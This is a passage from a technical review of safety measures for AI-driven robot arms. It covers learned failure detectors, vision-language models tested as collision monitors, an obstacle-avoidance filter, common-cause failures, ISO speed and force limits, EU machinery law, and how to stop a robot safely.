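On LIBERO-Object, only one successful attempt in nine triggers an alarm, but π0.5 fails so seldom that about half the alarms are false. The scores also combine all the LIBERO-Plus changes, including reworded instructions and new starting poses, so there is no separate detection rate for blur or bad light.

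The results for a second policy, X-VLA, are harder to trust. The feature score alone detects every failure on all four suites, but the combined detector misses 26% of the failures on LIBERO-Long. A detector that responds to either signal can't miss a failure that one of them catches, unless it used stricter limits when combining them.

On five real-robot tasks, the detector caught 33% to 89% of π0.5's failures and raised false alarms in 0% to 33% of successful attempts. Its alarm thresholds came from only 20 successful attempts per task, so one unusual attempt could shift them a lot.

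The detector adds only about a millisecond to π0.5's computing time, but its warning may come late. Seligmann and colleagues score detection time relative to the length of an attempt and combine it with precision, so their score can't be converted into seconds, but the averaging gives a rough estimate of the delay. If the chunks suddenly start to disagree and keep disagreeing, the averaged score needs seven replans to reach half the new level. At 0.4 seconds per replan, that takes 2.8 seconds, during which an arm moving at 0.25 metres per second travels 70 centimetres. A large disagreement would cross the limit sooner, and the feature score needs no averaging.

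*SAFE* (2025) instead trains a small network on the features of both successful and failed attempts. On simulated tasks it had not been trained on, the better version averaged a ROC-AUC of 78, meaning that a randomly chosen failure scored higher than a randomly chosen success about 78% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. The published tests did not include deliberately degraded images.

Both detectors set their limits by conformal prediction, which chooses a limit from the scores of earlier successful attempts. If an engineer accepts false alarms in 5% of successes, the method guarantees that rate on average, provided that new attempts resemble the earlier ones. A scratched lens breaks that condition, and the features may then look unusual in every attempt, even when the policy succeeds. *ActProbe* (2026) raises the related objection that a policy's features mix the scene's appearance with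 the policy's behaviour, so its detector uses only the actions.

Some failures produce little signal for either detector. Seligmann and colleagues warn that theirs can miss failures in which the policy confidently stops or ignores its instruction, and that it should not be the only safeguard when people are nearby.

### Vision-language models as collision monitors

A general-purpose vision-language model could in principle monitor the robot from outside and warn of a collision. *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human–Robot Collaboration* (Wang, Xu and Huang, 2026) tests this with TouchSafeBench, a benchmark of 2,940 simulated episodes in which a mobile robot with an arm shares a home with a person. A model receives images from three moments and must classify the robot as safe, touching the surroundings or touching a person. Another task is to warn of an imminent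 collision.

The main measure is Macro-F1. For each of the three answers, F1 combines precision P, the share of the model's uses of that answer that are correct, with recall R, the share of true cases that it finds:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

Suppose a model labels 100 cases as collisions with furniture, 60 of them correctly, and the test contains 150 such collisions. Precision is 60%, recall is 40% and F1 is 48%. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for the three answers, so a model can't score well by labeling everything safe.

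| Observer and images | Current state, Macro-F1 (%) | Early warning, Macro-F1 (%) | False alarms in near misses (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, four camera views | 56.2 | 47.5 | 74.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, two onboard views, coloured depth | 44.5 | 51.2 | 62.0 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, two onboard views | 49.6 | 42.3 | 34.0 |
| Human expert, four camera views | 74.1 | 75.3 | 22.2 |

The first two rows show the best model scores on the two tasks. Both models raise an alarm in most near misses, where the robot comes close to a person without touching anything. A monitor like this would stop the robot constantly and still miss many real collisions. Across all models and camera arrangements, the models recognised only about one in five collisions with the surroundings. They often missed these collisions because they judged furniture filling the gripper camera's view to be harmless.

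These images were clean, so the scores don't measure how the models handle blur or glare. On real recordings of a robot moving among people, GPT-5.5 did no better than chance at telling safe distances from near-collisions, so the result isn't just an artefact of simulated images.

Speed is another obstacle. In the warning task, the last image comes 0.17 to 0.67 seconds before contact with a person. BYOVLA's single request to GPT-4o took up to 3 seconds.

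### Filtering commands before they reach the motors

A safety filter does not need to predict whether the policy will fail. It compares each movement with a map of nearby obstacles and changes the movement if it would cause a collision. VLPSA, the filter that Wilkinson and colleagues built for π0.5, works as follows:

1. Depth sensors build a 3D grid that marks which small cubes of space contain something.
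2. Software calculates a function h over the free space by solving Poisson's equation, ∇²h = f, with f negative. The function is zero on every obstacle's surface and positive elsewhere. In two dimensions, it resembles a sheet pinned down at the obstacles and pushed up from below.
3. The policy's action chunk becomes a path for the gripper to follow.
4. Many times between replans, the filter finds the joint speeds closest to those the path requires that also satisfy dh/dt ≥ −α · h at hundreds of points on the arm and any object it holds.

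If α is 2 per second, h may fall by at most 0.20 per second when it is 0.10, and by at most 0.02 per second when it is 0.01. The arm can therefore keep approaching an obstacle more and more slowly without reaching it.

Solving a 1-centimetre grid over a workspace 2.4 metres wide takes about 92 milliseconds, which is too slow. VLPSA instead uses 3-centimetre cubes for the whole workspace and 1-centimetre cubes around the task, which together take under 5 milliseconds to solve. On the real arm, the filter adjusts the motion 150 times a second.

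On SafeLIBERO, the VLPSA filter raised π0.5's collision avoidance rate from 23.1% to 91.2%, its overall success rate from 49.1% to 55.5%, and its rate of success without a collision from 18.3% to 52.1%. VLSA, an earlier filter that protects only the gripper, avoided collisions in only 73.0% of attempts but had about the same rate of success without a collision (54.4%). When the target object changed between tasks, VLPSA lowered success from 49.5% to 39.0%, partly because the policy got stuck reaching for objects that the filter kept it from touching.

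Some collisions remained even though the simulator supplied noiseless depth. Wilkinson and colleagues point out that perfect sensing can't protect against an obstacle that no sensor has observed. A filter could treat all unseen space as occupied, but then the robot might be unable to reach into a cupboard.

The filter was not tested with degraded sensors. On the real Franka arm, it combines two laser scanners with two stereo cameras, so one dirty lens would not remove the whole map. However, an object detector determines which objects the arm may touch, and the software clears those objects from the map. If a bad image led the detector to mark the wrong spot, the software could clear a real obstacle from the filter's map.

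The filter also depends on calibration. It allows a 2-centimetre margin of error when it removes the arm's own surface from the map. A depth camera that has turned by 2° misplaces points 1 metre away by more than that, so the filter might treat the arm as an obstacle to avoid.

Pham, Luong and Le (2026), in *Successful but Unsafe*, built a simpler filter for simulated robots that drive through buildings. Depth readings and recent movement predicted collisions better than the policy's own scores did. One of the filter's rules needs no camera. If a forward command moves the robot less than 1 centimetre, the filter records the position and direction and blocks the same command there in future. Together with a depth check, this rule reduced the number of movement steps with a collision by 62% to 98% when obstacles stopped the robot instead of letting it slide past. A robot arm could use a similar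 rule by comparing its commanded and actual positions, but this would not prevent the first contact.

### When the policy and the monitor fail together

A monitor adds little protection if it fails whenever the policy does. If a policy and a monitor fail independently, each in 1% of attempts, both fail in 0.01% of attempts. If a tenth of each one's failures have a shared cause, such as a smear on a camera they both use, both fail in about 0.11% of attempts, eleven times as often. Engineers call these common-cause failures.

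A monitor that shares the policy's camera can still detect a bad image by looking for signs of the damage, such as unusual features or erratic action chunks. The danger is greatest when a bad image looks normal. If a smear hides a hand but the rest of the image looks familiar, the policy may reach towards the hand with smooth, consistent movements. A vision-language model given the same image would not detect the hand either.

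Two identical cameras can also fail together, because switching off one lamp darkens both. A laser scanner supplies its own light, and joint sensors need none. Seligmann and colleagues tested RAPT, a detector that uses only the arm's position, its gripper and its previous commands. They compared it with their own detector by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect detector. On the four real tasks where they list scores for both with π0.5, RAPT averages 0.76 and their detector 0.79. RAPT still depends indirectly on the cameras, because the policy that issues the commands uses them, but a bad image can't directly corrupt its position readings.

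### Speed and force limits without a camera

ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, covers the robot in part 1 and the complete installation in part 2. New editions of both parts replaced the 2011 editions in 2025. Part 2 now includes the 2016 guidance from ISO/TS 15066 on people sharing a workspace with robots. Wang and colleagues note that such safeguards work mainly through local sensing and control limits, without interpreting a scene from several cameras.

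Speed and separation monitoring requires the robot to stop before a person can reach it. The minimum distance is

S = v_h · (T_r + T_s) + v_r · T_r + B + C + Z,

where v_h and v_r are the speeds of the person and the robot, T_r is the system's reaction time, T_s is the stopping time and B is the braking distance. C allows for how far someone can reach in before the sensor responds, and Z covers errors in the measured positions. The usual assumption for a person's speed is 1.6 metres per second.

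With a reaction time of 0.1 seconds, a stopping time of 0.3 seconds and a robot moving at 0.25 metres per second, S is about 0.70 metres plus C and Z. The person's movement accounts for 0.64 metres of that, so slowing the arm saves much space only if the arm also stops sooner. The method also requires a sensor that reliably detects people, so an ordinary camera with a dirty lens is poorly suited to it.

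Power and force limiting permits contact but restricts how hard the robot may hit or press. ISO/TS 15066 limits sustained force on a hand to 140 newtons and the force of a brief impact to 280 newtons. For the face, it limits sustained force to 65 newtons and allows no impact. The 200-newton threshold in SafeVLA-Bench is therefore too high a limit for sustained contact with people.

Force sensors can detect a steady push in time for the arm to stop, but the force of an impact may peak before the arm can react. Only a lower speed reliably reduces that peak. Halving the speed halves the peak force and cuts the arm's kinetic energy to a quarter.

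Slowing the arm does not reduce the force of a steady push, but software can limit that force by keeping the commanded position close to the actual one. For an arm with a stiffness of 5,000 newtons per metre, a maximum gap of 1.3 centimetres limits the push to 65 newtons, whatever the camera shows.

ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them, but the EU's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) is law. It was adopted on 14 June 2023 and replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive from 20 January 2027. It requires outside assessment of safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. Machines with such behaviour must also stay within their defined task and movement space, and the manufacturer must make it possible to correct them at all times. A learned detector that triggers a protective stop could fall under the assessment rule, particularly if it keeps learning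 in use, while a fixed force limit would not.

### When stopping is dangerous

A robot can stop by cutting power at once, by braking under control and then cutting power, or by braking and keeping its motors on to hold its position. The safest choice depends on what the robot is doing.

Suppose an arm carries a mug of hot tea at 0.25 metres per second. If it stops within 0.05 seconds, it travels only 6 millimetres further, but it decelerates at 5 metres per second squared. Under a steady deceleration at that rate, the tea's surface would settle at a slope of about 27°, so the tea may spill. Stopping over half a second reduces the slope to 3°, but the arm travels 6 centimetres. If a person's hand is 3 centimetres ahead, the slower stop would hit it, so the faster stop may be less harmful even if it spills the tea, unless the tea would land on the hand.

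Cutting power can also open some grippers and drop whatever they hold. If the arm has trapped someone's hand against a table, holding still keeps the hand trapped. Backing the arm out along the path it just took is often better. The joint readings record that path, and it was clear a moment earlier, though someone may have moved into it since.

A two-legged robot must constantly correct its balance to stay upright. Treated as a simple pendulum with its weight 0.9 metres above the floor, it would tip from a 2° lean to 30° within about a second of losing power. It can balance using joint and motion sensors, so it could still stop walking and lower itself to the floor without usable camera images. Engineers have to develop and test that movement in advance.

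If half of a detector's alarms are false, cutting power each time could cause more harm than it prevents. A robot could instead respond to a weak warning by slowing down and taking another image, and reserve a hard stop for contact or for a person too close to avoid. Slowing down gives the robot time to get a usable image before it moves far, but does not help if the lens stays dirty.
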